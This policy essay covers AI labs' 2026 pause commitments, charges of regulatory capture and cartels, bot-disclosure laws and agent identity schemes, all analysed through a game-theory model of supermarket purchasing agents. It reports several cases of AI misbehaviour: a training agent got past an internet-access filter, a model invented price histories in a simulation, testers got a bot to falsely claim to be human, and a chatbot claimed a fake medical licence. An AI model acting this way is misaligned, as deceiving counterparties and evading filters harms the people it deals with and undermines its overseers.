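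The ban on television advertising seems to have been good for the tobacco companies. The economists Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin concluded in 1988 that it had benefited tobacco shareholders, and Woodrow Eckard found in 1991 that it had weakened competition in the industry. It also made new brands harder to launch, so raising rivals' costs may have been part of its appeal to the companies.

The public gained less from the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act than its title suggests. Cigarette consumption per adult fell in each of the three years before the advertising ban and rose in each of the three years after. One likely reason is that most of the warnings about smoking went off the air along with the advertisements. A rule that solves the firms' own dilemma can therefore leave outsiders no better off. The same could be true of a rule on bluffing that a chain supports for its own profit.

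### Competition between laboratories

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI. They argued that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety, which would make responsible development a collective action problem. They identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each has a counterpart in the supermarket model.

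| Condition | In the supermarket model |
|---|---|
| High trust: each expects the others to cooperate | higher p |
| Shared upside: mutual cooperation is worth more | more than 10 each when both are honest |
| Low exposure: a lone cooperator loses little | lower l |
| Low advantage: exploiting a cooperator brings little | lower g |
| Shared downside: mutual defection is costly for all | higher d |

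Of the five, only trust is a matter of assurance. The other four change the payoffs, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game or make assurance unnecessary. A laboratory that asks for help with a collective action problem may be asking for any of the five.

A more recent model draws similar distinctions. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in the New Indian Express, describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute about a race between two developers. In one outcome both pause, and in another both race. The third, called Trust, is an assurance game in which both would rather pause but each fears that the other will take advantage. In the fourth, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake it.

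The newspaper places the proposals of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in the Subversion case, because he expects Chinese developers to keep going and wants export controls to hold them back. American laboratories could therefore be in an assurance game with each other while facing a rival that American law cannot bind. The newspaper adds that verification would be hard even with a treaty. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering users' questions.

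### Restraint before any law

#### Anthropic's policy on pausing

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 the company dropped that promise and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to the AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake*, the company reasoned that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one is less able to do the safety research that the most advanced models require.

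This looks like conditional cooperation, but it depends on rivals' positions rather than their actions. A laboratory with a long lead can pause safely even if everyone behind it is racing. Askell and her co-authors would call this low exposure, which is different from high trust. Similarly, in the supermarket model, a chain with m = 4 holds back whatever its rival does if being the only honest one would lose it 6 instead of 9. The policy therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic would pause without a lead if its rivals had verifiably paused too.

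In June, Anthropic said that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It argued that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever continued, so several well-resourced laboratories would have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who oversees it. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* sets out these conditions. A conditional cooperator would ask for them, but so would a free rider that expected strict oversight of others and weak oversight of itself.

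#### A commitment that a rival matched

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that laboratories slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Amodei said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, without waiting for others, and he called on governments to make other companies do the same. He described this access as the key to verifying any later promise about pace.

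Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said that his company would follow, though no law required it to, as Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. This is the closest the laboratories came to conditional cooperation in 2026. Such a step could also create assurance, because an evaluator inside a rival's offices can see what a public pledge does not reveal.

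But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so a free rider might do it for the good publicity. Both companies also seem to have delivered less than they promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises both for letting evaluators in but says that the access falls short of an employee's, partly because the laboratories have trade secrets to protect. Evaluators may also lack independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic would want to know whether Accenture would risk that income by reporting something damaging.

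On 29 September the leading laboratories signed an accord at the White House in which they agreed to police themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the accord recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to the embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, and two months later *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement. Signing it was therefore closer to cheap talk than to a binding commitment, and experiments on pledges give little reason to expect much from a standard text that every competitor signs.

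#### Pauses by one company

Critics pointed out that the companies could slow down whenever they liked. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted in mid-September that none had named a model it would delay. By then Anthropic had paused some cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training, but both it and OpenAI had also just released new models.

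Both companies later made larger sacrifices. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what the company called a "real competitive cost". On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

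These pauses don't fit any of the three explanations well. A free rider wouldn't pause, a firm that wants assurance would wait until it had some, and a firm that wants to burden its rivals gains nothing by burdening only itself. For sacrifices of this size, the companies behaved more like unconditional cooperators, perhaps because a few weeks' delay is a small enough loss for conscience to outweigh. The same company could still need assurance before it stopped for a year, just as people in the sequential prisoner's dilemma changed their strategy when the payoffs changed.

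The pauses may also have been in the companies' own interest. OpenAI's followed an incident in which an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A company that can't contain its own agents risks lawsuits and public anger, so OpenAI might have paused even if it had no rivals. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way, since Amodei said no particular incident had caused it.

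It is also hard to say how far the delay set Anthropic back. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, which will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public eleven days earlier, and its share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. We can't infer what investors thought of the delay from one day's price, but the rise gives no sign that they saw it as a heavy loss. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated a few weeks before that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even with the delay, the company may be moving faster than it did before it began to call for a slower pace.

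#### OpenAI's complaint about missing information

On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposals, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. They also want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new threshold of capability. In a passage quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, they write that shared standards are needed so that developers don't suffer for being more cautious.

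OpenAI says in the memo that it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards, NDTV Profit reports. This is an unusually direct statement of the assurance problem, but a free rider could say the same. OpenAI's offer to regularly publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is better evidence, because the figures are commercially sensitive and a laboratory that planned to race in secret would have good reason to withhold them. But OpenAI measures perplexity itself, so rivals would need an evaluator to check the figures before relying on them.

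Nobody has yet seen what any of these companies would do if its rivals were certain to be restrained and it was not. In the race model by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, a team in that position often takes advantage of its rival.

### Small firms and the charge of capture

In September, Donald Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express pointed to an answer from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture.

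David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, makes this charge against Anthropic. He argues that testing, audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb, but that the many companies with small custom models cannot. The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 4 per cent at one that earns $500 million.

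Anthropic's June proposal would exempt smaller companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A firm trying to crush startups would be unlikely to propose exempting them, so this counts against the third explanation in the table of predictions, at least where the rivals are small.

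Sacks doubts that the exemption will last. Leading models now take about 10²⁷ operations to train, 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Many more firms will cross a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations as computing gets cheaper. But the June proposal would still exempt them if they stayed below both financial limits, so his objection is much stronger against a rule based on computing alone. Anthropic also proposed reviewing the criteria at least once a year.

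Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest avoiding the dispute by regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, as American law regulates banks and insurers, instead of defining the law's scope by a model's features. They argue that a threshold based on computing power soon goes out of date, and that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model. Such a law would also deliberately exempt small developers.

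But exemptions may protect startups less than they appear to. Disclosure laws in California and New York apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, but according to Lawfare, startups dispute that this spares them extra compliance work. One possible reason is that large customers demand the same paperwork from every supplier. Exemptions also raise a safety concern. VandeHei and Allen note that advocates of regulation have long warned that small models can be dangerous, especially those anyone can download and modify. A law that exempts small developers is therefore easier to defend against the charge of capture but gives large developers less assurance.

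The laboratories' most important rivals are not startups. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. An industry-wide speed limit could preserve that lead, whatever its effect on startups. A wish to keep the lead would explain Amodei's support for a common limit, but not a delay that applied to Anthropic alone. It also does not explain why OpenAI, which by Karpf's account was losing, wants shared limits too.

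Vice President JD Vance said it felt "a little bit weird" that so many AI companies were begging for regulation, and called it "a bit of a Trojan horse". His suspicion is reasonable, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game would also ask for regulation. Each company controls only its own release dates, so its request for a law can be sincere even though it could slow down alone. The American Conservative quotes Amodei, who wrote in September that regulation also covers companies unwilling to cooperate.

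### The charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian laboratory Cohere, agrees that AI needs guardrails but questions who will write them. In September OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body for the industry, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Gomez accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, as Taha reports in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*. He particularly opposed Amodei's suggestion that the government exempt the laboratories from parts of antitrust law so that they could coordinate.

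Gomez competes with these companies, so he has an interest in the outcome, but his objection is economically sound. In most industries, an agreement among the leading firms to improve their products more slowly would be plainly illegal, because it would save them the expense of competing and leave customers with worse products. The cigarette makers asked for the same kind of exemption in 1969. An agreement on pace could both reduce a real danger and raise the companies' profits, and their support for it would look the same whichever of these they wanted.

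The legal risk also matters for assurance, because laboratories that cannot legally discuss their plans will find it harder to trust each other. By November lawyers were publishing advice on how to limit that risk, such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino 2026). Huamani and Chan report that Altman said OpenAI could begin its safety work without waiting for an exemption or a law. That is true where a company acts alone or lets in evaluators, but not necessarily for joint limits on the pace of development. Amodei himself wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support.

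A statute would address part of Gomez's objection. Elected legislators would set the limits in public, firms outside the leading group could argue for changes, and companies would not need a private agreement. Congress restricted cigarette companies by statute, though the law still helped them. Amodei now says that only a legal requirement can ensure that every company complies. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found in July that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted independent testing before release and a single body to set standards, but that Amodei went further and wanted a federal agency that could block a release.

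### Enforcement against the companies themselves

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the agency he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A firm with any of the three motives might request such protection.

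In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Five months later Amodei was still asking for a power to block both training and releases. A firm that wanted rules only for its competitors might have changed its mind by then. But a company may prefer a statute with defined limits to orders it can't predict, so asking for one doesn't prove that Anthropic would welcome strict enforcement.

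The November essay also provides a clear test of the suspicion that companies back weak laws to prevent strong ones. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as writing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, which states may exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from being sued for the harm they cause. A company that wanted a weak federal law to protect itself would have asked for the opposite on both points. Amodei's position could change during negotiations over a bill, which might pass only if it overrides state laws.

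How the companies treat existing rules is less encouraging. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's disclosure law and kept a separate policy of its own, which he takes as a sign that it will give regulators one document and follow another when necessary. He also expects that any laboratory could game a mandatory risk report if it wanted to. A company may have innocent reasons for keeping a legal filing apart from its internal policy. Still, once a law applies, how a company treats easy loopholes like this is the conduct to watch.

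### Rules for models and rules for agents' conduct

All of these proposals concern how laboratories build and release models, not how an agent treats the people and firms it deals with on a principal's behalf. A model could pass tests for all four dangers in Amodei's June essay and still invent a competitor's quote when buying for a supermarket. Claude Opus 5.5, which made up price histories in Andon Labs' simulation, comes from the company that has asked most insistently for regulation.

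Existing liability law, which Amodei wants to keep, might hold a laboratory liable if its agent defrauded a supplier. But the supplier can sue only after it has been harmed and has found out, so the possibility of a lawsuit gives a supermarket chain little assurance about how its rival's agent is bargaining today.

A laboratory worried about losing control of AI has a selfish reason to want everyone restrained, because it would itself suffer in a disaster. A supermarket chain that uses the laboratory's models has no comparable fear of its agents bluffing, since most of the harm falls on its suppliers. So even if Anthropic and OpenAI turn out to be conditional cooperators about pausing, the firms deploying their models may not be conditional cooperators about honesty.

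A dispute closer to agents' conduct began in November 2025, when Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser posed as a human customer's ordinary browser. Amazon relied on existing law against unauthorised access to computers and did not need a new rule. It also has its own shopping agent, so it may want all agents to be open about what they are, or it may simply want to keep a competitor's agent out of its shop. How its own agent approaches other companies' shops would help to show which. If Amazon wanted assurance, it should be willing to have that agent identify itself wherever rivals' agents reliably do the same, even if no court requires it.

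## Bot disclosure laws as a mandated floor

Several governments already require AI agents to disclose that they are machines, while the rules the laboratories are asking for don't exist yet. A disclosure law is a mandated floor, a legal minimum of conduct for every principal's agent. The floor is low, because an agent can disclose that it is a machine and then invent a quote. It is still a useful test case, because an honest agent can lose business by meeting it and because California's version has been in force since 2019.

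### What disclosure costs

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, measured how much disclosure reduces sales in real calls. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive scripted sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and were four times more effective than inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by more than 79.7 per cent. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

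The loss was smaller when the chatbot disclosed late, and among customers who had used AI before. Far more people have used AI now than in 2019, so the loss might be smaller if the experiment were repeated. People may also mind AI less when they aren't talking to it. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* found that consumers responded better to adverts when they learned that ChatGPT had helped write them.

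Each customer in the sales experiment heard from only one seller, so a sale lost through disclosure didn't go to a rival who kept quiet. The seller would probably have lost it even if every other caller had disclosed too. In the supermarket model, a chain loses more by being honest when its rival bluffs, but the loss from disclosure in the experiment seems to depend little on rivals, so a guarantee that they will disclose too would do little to reduce it. Sellers might even prefer a market in which nobody discloses.

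#### Cooperation with a known machine

Disclosure can also leave the counterpart worse off. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with either another person or a learning algorithm. They told about half the participants the truth about their partner and lied to the rest.

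Participants cooperated 46 per cent of the time with the algorithm and 41 per cent with people. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, which cancelled the algorithm's advantage. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, whatever the partner had done before. Telling another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as a human changed almost nothing.

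Participants who cooperated less also tended to earn less, and the algorithm made this worse by adapting. It keeps a running estimate of the payoff it can get, and as the estimate falls, it becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The estimate fell furthest with people who knew they were playing a bot.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues therefore ask whether people might agree to let machines hide their nature. People would have to consent to a general policy, because a machine that asked each person for permission to pass as human would reveal that it was a machine. The case for such a policy is strongest where cooperation benefits both sides, as it does in this game. It is weaker in sales, where a customer who buys less from a known chatbot may be better off.

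#### Bargaining under an AI label

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports the most useful experiment for the assurance claim, because the experiment varied how many of the other players carried the label. Its 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three over 12 points. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. The points lost value every second and were worthless after two minutes. Each group played ten rounds, and one randomly drawn round determined each player's bonus.

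All the players were human, but the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", and players didn't know their own label. In groups with both labels, players shown as AI earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18 per cent less than the £0.879 earned by those shown as human. They took part in agreements in slightly fewer rounds (83.5 per cent, compared with 88.2), but 71 per cent of the gap came from the worse terms they got when they did agree. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent with each label opened by offering 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

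Some participants read that the AI players were acting for people who had delegated their decisions. This hardly changed the gap, which was £0.148 a round, compared with £0.160 for AI that acted independently. The formal test narrowly failed to rule out a small effect. People who send an agent to bargain may therefore lose money themselves when it is labelled. The label made no detectable difference in the public goods game of Mutzner and colleagues, but players there could not single out the bot.

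How much a player gained by appearing human depended on the labels of the other two:

| The two opponents appear as | Estimated gain from appearing human, per round |
|---|---|
| Both human | £0.147 |
| One of each | £0.121 |
| Both AI | £0.100 |

Suppose players could choose their own label, and appearing human meant hiding the use of an agent. A principal who cared only about money would hide it in every row. A principal who would give up at most 12 pence a round to avoid hiding it would disclose if both others did, and hide if neither did. This is an assurance game, but only for principals whose limit is between about 10 and 15 pence. The statistical uncertainty is larger than the difference between the top and bottom rows, so the true range may be narrower or may not exist.

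Groups in which everyone appeared as AI earned £0.768 each, only about 5 per cent less than all-human groups. Most of what a player lost by carrying the AI label evidently went to players without it, unlike the lost sales in the telephone experiment. A disclosure rule that applied to everyone would remove most of this disadvantage. But players would earn no more than in a market where everyone passed as human, so those who cared only about money would have no reason to vote for the rule.

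### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) was the first law of its kind in the United States, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019). It prohibits a person from using a bot to communicate with someone in California online only if the person intends to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity, does so to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, and wants to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A person who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

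California's bot disclosure law is much narrower than National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026) suggests. The article describes a duty on any bot that communicates with a Californian, but a bot selling a bicycle breaks the law only if it both passes as a person and lies to the buyer about the bicycle. A bot that discloses that it is a bot and then lies may still break other laws. The law also covers only automated online accounts, so the telephone chatbots that Luo and colleagues studied would probably fall outside it.

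The definition of a bot is also open to argument. It covers accounts where "all or substantially all" of the activity is not the result of a person. According to ABTL (2019), a publication for business trial lawyers, nobody had settled what "substantially all" means. A chain might argue that its agent is not a bot if an employee approves each message with a click.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, whatever their intent, to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know by their first interaction that they are dealing with AI. Providers are the companies that develop an AI system or market it as their own. The duty doesn't apply when it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that the system is AI. It has been in force since 2 August 2026. The EU's amendments that year postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not this duty.

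Mondaq's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency To Risk Management* compares California's rules with simpler ones in Maine and Utah. Maine requires disclosure whenever a reasonable consumer could think they are dealing with a person, but doesn't specify when the disclosure must come. A seller there might try to disclose late, which Luo and colleagues found less costly. In Utah, an agent in an ordinary consumer sale has to disclose only if the customer clearly asks. A firm can avoid penalties for a wrong answer if its agent discloses at the outset and throughout. For sensitive dealings in regulated occupations, such as some health or financial services, Utah requires a prominent disclosure even if the customer doesn't ask.

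| Law | When the duty applies | What it requires | Penalty and enforcer | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force 2019 | The user of a bot intends to deceive, to affect a sale or a vote | Disclosure, which removes liability | None named in the law | People and companies in California |
| Maine, 2025 | A reasonable consumer could mistake the agent for a person | Clear notice, at no fixed time | Up to $10,000 for an intentional violation, under the state's law on unfair trade practices | Consumers |
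| Utah, as amended in 2025 | The consumer clearly asks, or the dealing is high-risk | A truthful answer, or a prominent notice | Up to $2,500 per violation, from the state's consumer protection division | Consumers |
| EU, 2026 | An AI system deals directly with people and this isn't obvious | Notice by the first interaction | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, from national authorities | Natural persons |

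The EU's rule binds the company that supplies the agent, while the American rules mostly bind the firm that uses it. The European approach can give firms more assurance about each other. If several chains buy agents from one vendor, a single change to the vendor's software makes all those agents disclose that they are bots, and no chain has to wonder how the others have instructed theirs.

Newer American laws are stricter, but they mostly concern chatbots that act as companions. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, lets private individuals sue, unlike the 2018 law. Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny* notes that it excludes customer-service bots. New York, Connecticut and Washington have also passed companion laws, the last of which takes effect in January 2027. In October 2026, New York added a ban on certain chatbot features for minors, with penalties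 of up to $25,000 per violation. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reports that the ban exempts bots that only do customer service. Legislators have so far reserved their heaviest penalties for chatbots that might harm children, and left agents that buy and sell under the older, weaker rules.

#### A stricter rule that failed

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) came close to setting a real floor for commercial agents. It would have dropped the 2018 law's test of intent. Any autonomous bot that a reasonable person could take for human would have had to disclose at first contact that it was a bot and answer truthfully when asked. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The bill passed the Assembly, but a committee held it back in August 2025, and the 2018 wording remains in force.

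The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that requiring all bots to disclose themselves, not just deceptive ones, would violate the constitutional right to free speech. It argued that some chatbots only pass on words that a person wrote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) replies that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements, and that a bot could still discuss anything after disclosing that it is a bot. It concedes that some bots might follow a person's message so closely that the requirement would affect that person's own speech. The objection is much weaker for a purchasing agent that composes its own offers.

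### What an expected penalty does to the game

The supermarket model can represent a disclosure law if we read "aggressive" as hiding that the agent is a machine. As with a fine for bluffing, the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) then adds to m. With the earlier numbers (g = 3, l = 9, d = 3), a chain with m = 1 faces the following:

| Expected penalty | m including the penalty | Type of game | Share of rivals that must disclose before the chain does |
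|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | prisoner's dilemma | no share is enough |
| 3 | 4 | assurance game | 67% |
| 4 | 5 | assurance game | 33% |
| 6 | 7 | disclosure always best | 0% |

The game changes at penalties of 2 and 5, as it did for bluffing. Between those values, the chain still needs some confidence that its rival will disclose before it will do so itself, though above 3.5 it would disclose even if it thought its rival was just as likely to hide.

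Meeting these thresholds may take little enforcement. If one unit in the model is worth one dollar per conversation and the penalty is the $1,000 that California rejected, courts would have to penalise more than two in every thousand concealed conversations to create an assurance game, and more than five in every thousand to make disclosure best in every case. Prosecutors could also use one firm's records to prove thousands of violations at once.

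The chance of a penalty may depend on what rivals do, though. Suppose an attorney general can bring only one case a year, and the fine is 6. If only one chain hides its agent's nature, it is sure to be fined, and it earns 6 instead of the 10 it would earn by disclosing. If both hide, each has an even chance of being fined, so its expected loss is only 3. Each then earns 3 on average, whereas a chain that disclosed alone would earn 1, so both keep hiding. The fine would end the practice if both chains were certain to pay it, but with only one case a year, they are left in an assurance game.

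The attorney general could escape this without a larger budget by announcing which chain would be sued first. That chain would expect 0 from hiding and 1 from disclosing, so it would disclose. The other chain would then be the only possible defendant, so it would disclose too.

### Enforcement so far

No prominent lawsuit appears to rest on California's 2018 bot disclosure law, which specifies neither a penalty nor an enforcer. Prosecutors could probably use the state's general law against unfair competition, which covers any unlawful business practice, but they would have to prove both an intent to mislead and a purpose of deceiving.

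States have acted against chatbots under other laws. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that attorneys general rely on long-standing law instead of new AI statutes. The case closest to disclosure is in Pennsylvania, where a task force has been looking for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals since February 2026. An investigator opened an account with Character.AI, a service that offers invented personalities, and talked to "Emilie", a chatbot described as a doctor of psychiatry. White's *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* (2026) reports that a lawsuit alleges Emilie claimed a Pennsylvania licence and supplied a fake number for it.

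Mondaq's *Character Flaw* explains that the state sued under its Medical Practice Act and asked the court to stop the conduct. An order to stop doesn't take away money a firm has already made, so it adds to m only through legal costs, bad publicity and the threat of punishment for disobeying. Character.AI answered that it already displayed warnings that its characters were not real. Such warnings might satisfy a law that requires only a notice, even if the character later claims to be human, which is a good reason for a separate duty to answer truthfully.

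No published study appears to have measured how many commercial agents comply with any of these laws. California might have had figures if its legislators had kept an early version of the 2018 bill, which would have required online platforms to let users report undisclosed bots, respond quickly to those reports and send regular reports to the attorney general (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1001*, 2018). The final law imposes no duty on the platforms' service providers.

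The limited evidence suggests that violations would be easy to miss. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a study of 1,000 people in which most could not tell a bot's social media posts from a person's. In related work, the same researchers opened bot accounts that the platforms failed to detect. The committee also describes a *WIRED* test of a customer-service bot from Bland AI. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was AI, but the testers easily got it to claim that it was human. California's law would not reach a firm whose agent made such a claim against the firm's wishes, because the firm would have no intent to mislead.

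Investigators can easily check whether a firm discloses its bots. They can contact the firm as a customer, ask whether they are talking to a human, and keep the answer as proof. A rival can do the same, so a chain that would disclose if others did can find out whether they do. Bluffing is harder to prove, because showing that an agent invented a quote means establishing that no other supplier ever made the offer. If states rarely enforce the disclosure rule even though it is easy to check, a rule against bluffing will need much better means of detection.

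### Foreign principals

California's law covers anyone who uses a bot on a person in California, wherever they are based, and the EU's applies to foreign companies that put AI systems on the European market. But it is hard to collect a fine from a seller with no assets in the country. The California committee accepted that bad actors would probably not disclose, but hoped that honest disclosures would teach consumers how common bots are and make them more careful.

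Disclosure laws could also make hidden bots more convincing. Once most bots announce themselves, people may assume that a caller who doesn't is human. The bargaining experiment found that appearing human brought smaller gains when the other players carried the AI label, but its participants had little reason to doubt the labels, and only about 9 per cent said afterwards that they had doubted them.

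In the model, a disclosure law that cannot reach some firms can also fail to make the others disclose. Suppose that 40 per cent of a chain's rivals are abroad, where they cannot be fined, and hide what their agents are. With an expected penalty of 3, the chain needs two thirds of its rivals to disclose before it will. At most 60 per cent will, so it hides too. With an expected penalty of 4, it would disclose, because it would need only a third of its rivals to do so. But it would earn 6.4 instead of the 10 it would earn if every rival disclosed, so it would have good reason to lobby against the law.

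### Dealings between two agents

Most of these laws protect a human who might be fooled. The EU requires disclosure to natural persons, and Maine and Utah require it to consumers. When a supermarket's agent writes to a supplier's agent and no person reads the messages, none of the three laws clearly applies. Even a human sales manager at the supplier may get no protection in Maine or Utah, because the manager is at work and not acting as a consumer.

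California may be an exception. The early version of its bill protected "natural persons", but the final law protects any "person" and defines the word to include companies. A supplier could therefore argue that it was misled when a bot misled its agent. No court seems to have decided whether software can be misled about another agent's "artificial identity".

The supplier would gain little by winning that argument. Its agent can bargain just as well with a machine as with a person, and the supplier needs to know whether the competing quote exists. To be useful between agents, a legal floor would have to forbid invented offers, whether a person or a machine receives them. Enforcing it would require access to the buyer's records or technical proof of the limits under which the buyer's agent runs.

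## Verified identity and certification of agents

A supplier who gets a message from a supermarket's purchasing agent might want proof of who the agent acts for, what that principal has authorised it to do, which model and instructions it runs, and how it will behave. Only the last would show whether a competing quote the agent cites is real, and it is the hardest to prove.

| What the supplier wants proved | Method | Use in 2026 | What a dishonest chain could still do |
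|---|---|---|---|
| Who stands behind the agent | Signed web requests | Some large agents | Bluff under its own name |
| What the agent may do | Signed permissions | Mainly payments | Bluff within its authority |
| Which model and instructions it runs | Hardware attestation | Some cloud services | Give the agent false information |
| How it will behave | Testing | Mostly research | Behave differently outside the test |

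Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running copy of an AI system carry an identifier, which others could use to look up facts such as its record of incidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and another group of colleagues, distinguishes binding an agent to a legally responsible person from certifying how the agent behaves. A scheme that reliably identifies the responsible person may certify nothing about the agent's behavior.

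### Who stands behind an agent and what it may do

Browsers send websites a "user-agent string", a line of text that names the program making the request. Anyone can change this text, so it proves nothing. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake:

1. The agent's vendor creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other on its own website.
2. With each request, the agent's software sends the address of the public key, an expiry time and a signature that only the private key could have produced. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting, so nobody can reuse it elsewhere.
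3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The site decides whether to serve the agent.

In 2025, OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests using a method called Web Bot Auth. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group on the method the same year.

The signature identifies the vendor, but a thousand chains may use the same vendor. Tobin South and colleagues, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), propose solving this by extending the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. One digital token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. A third, the delegation token, links the two and lists what the agent may do and until when. A supplier could then confirm that a particular chain had authorised this agent to buy up to 500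 crates of tomatoes by Friday.

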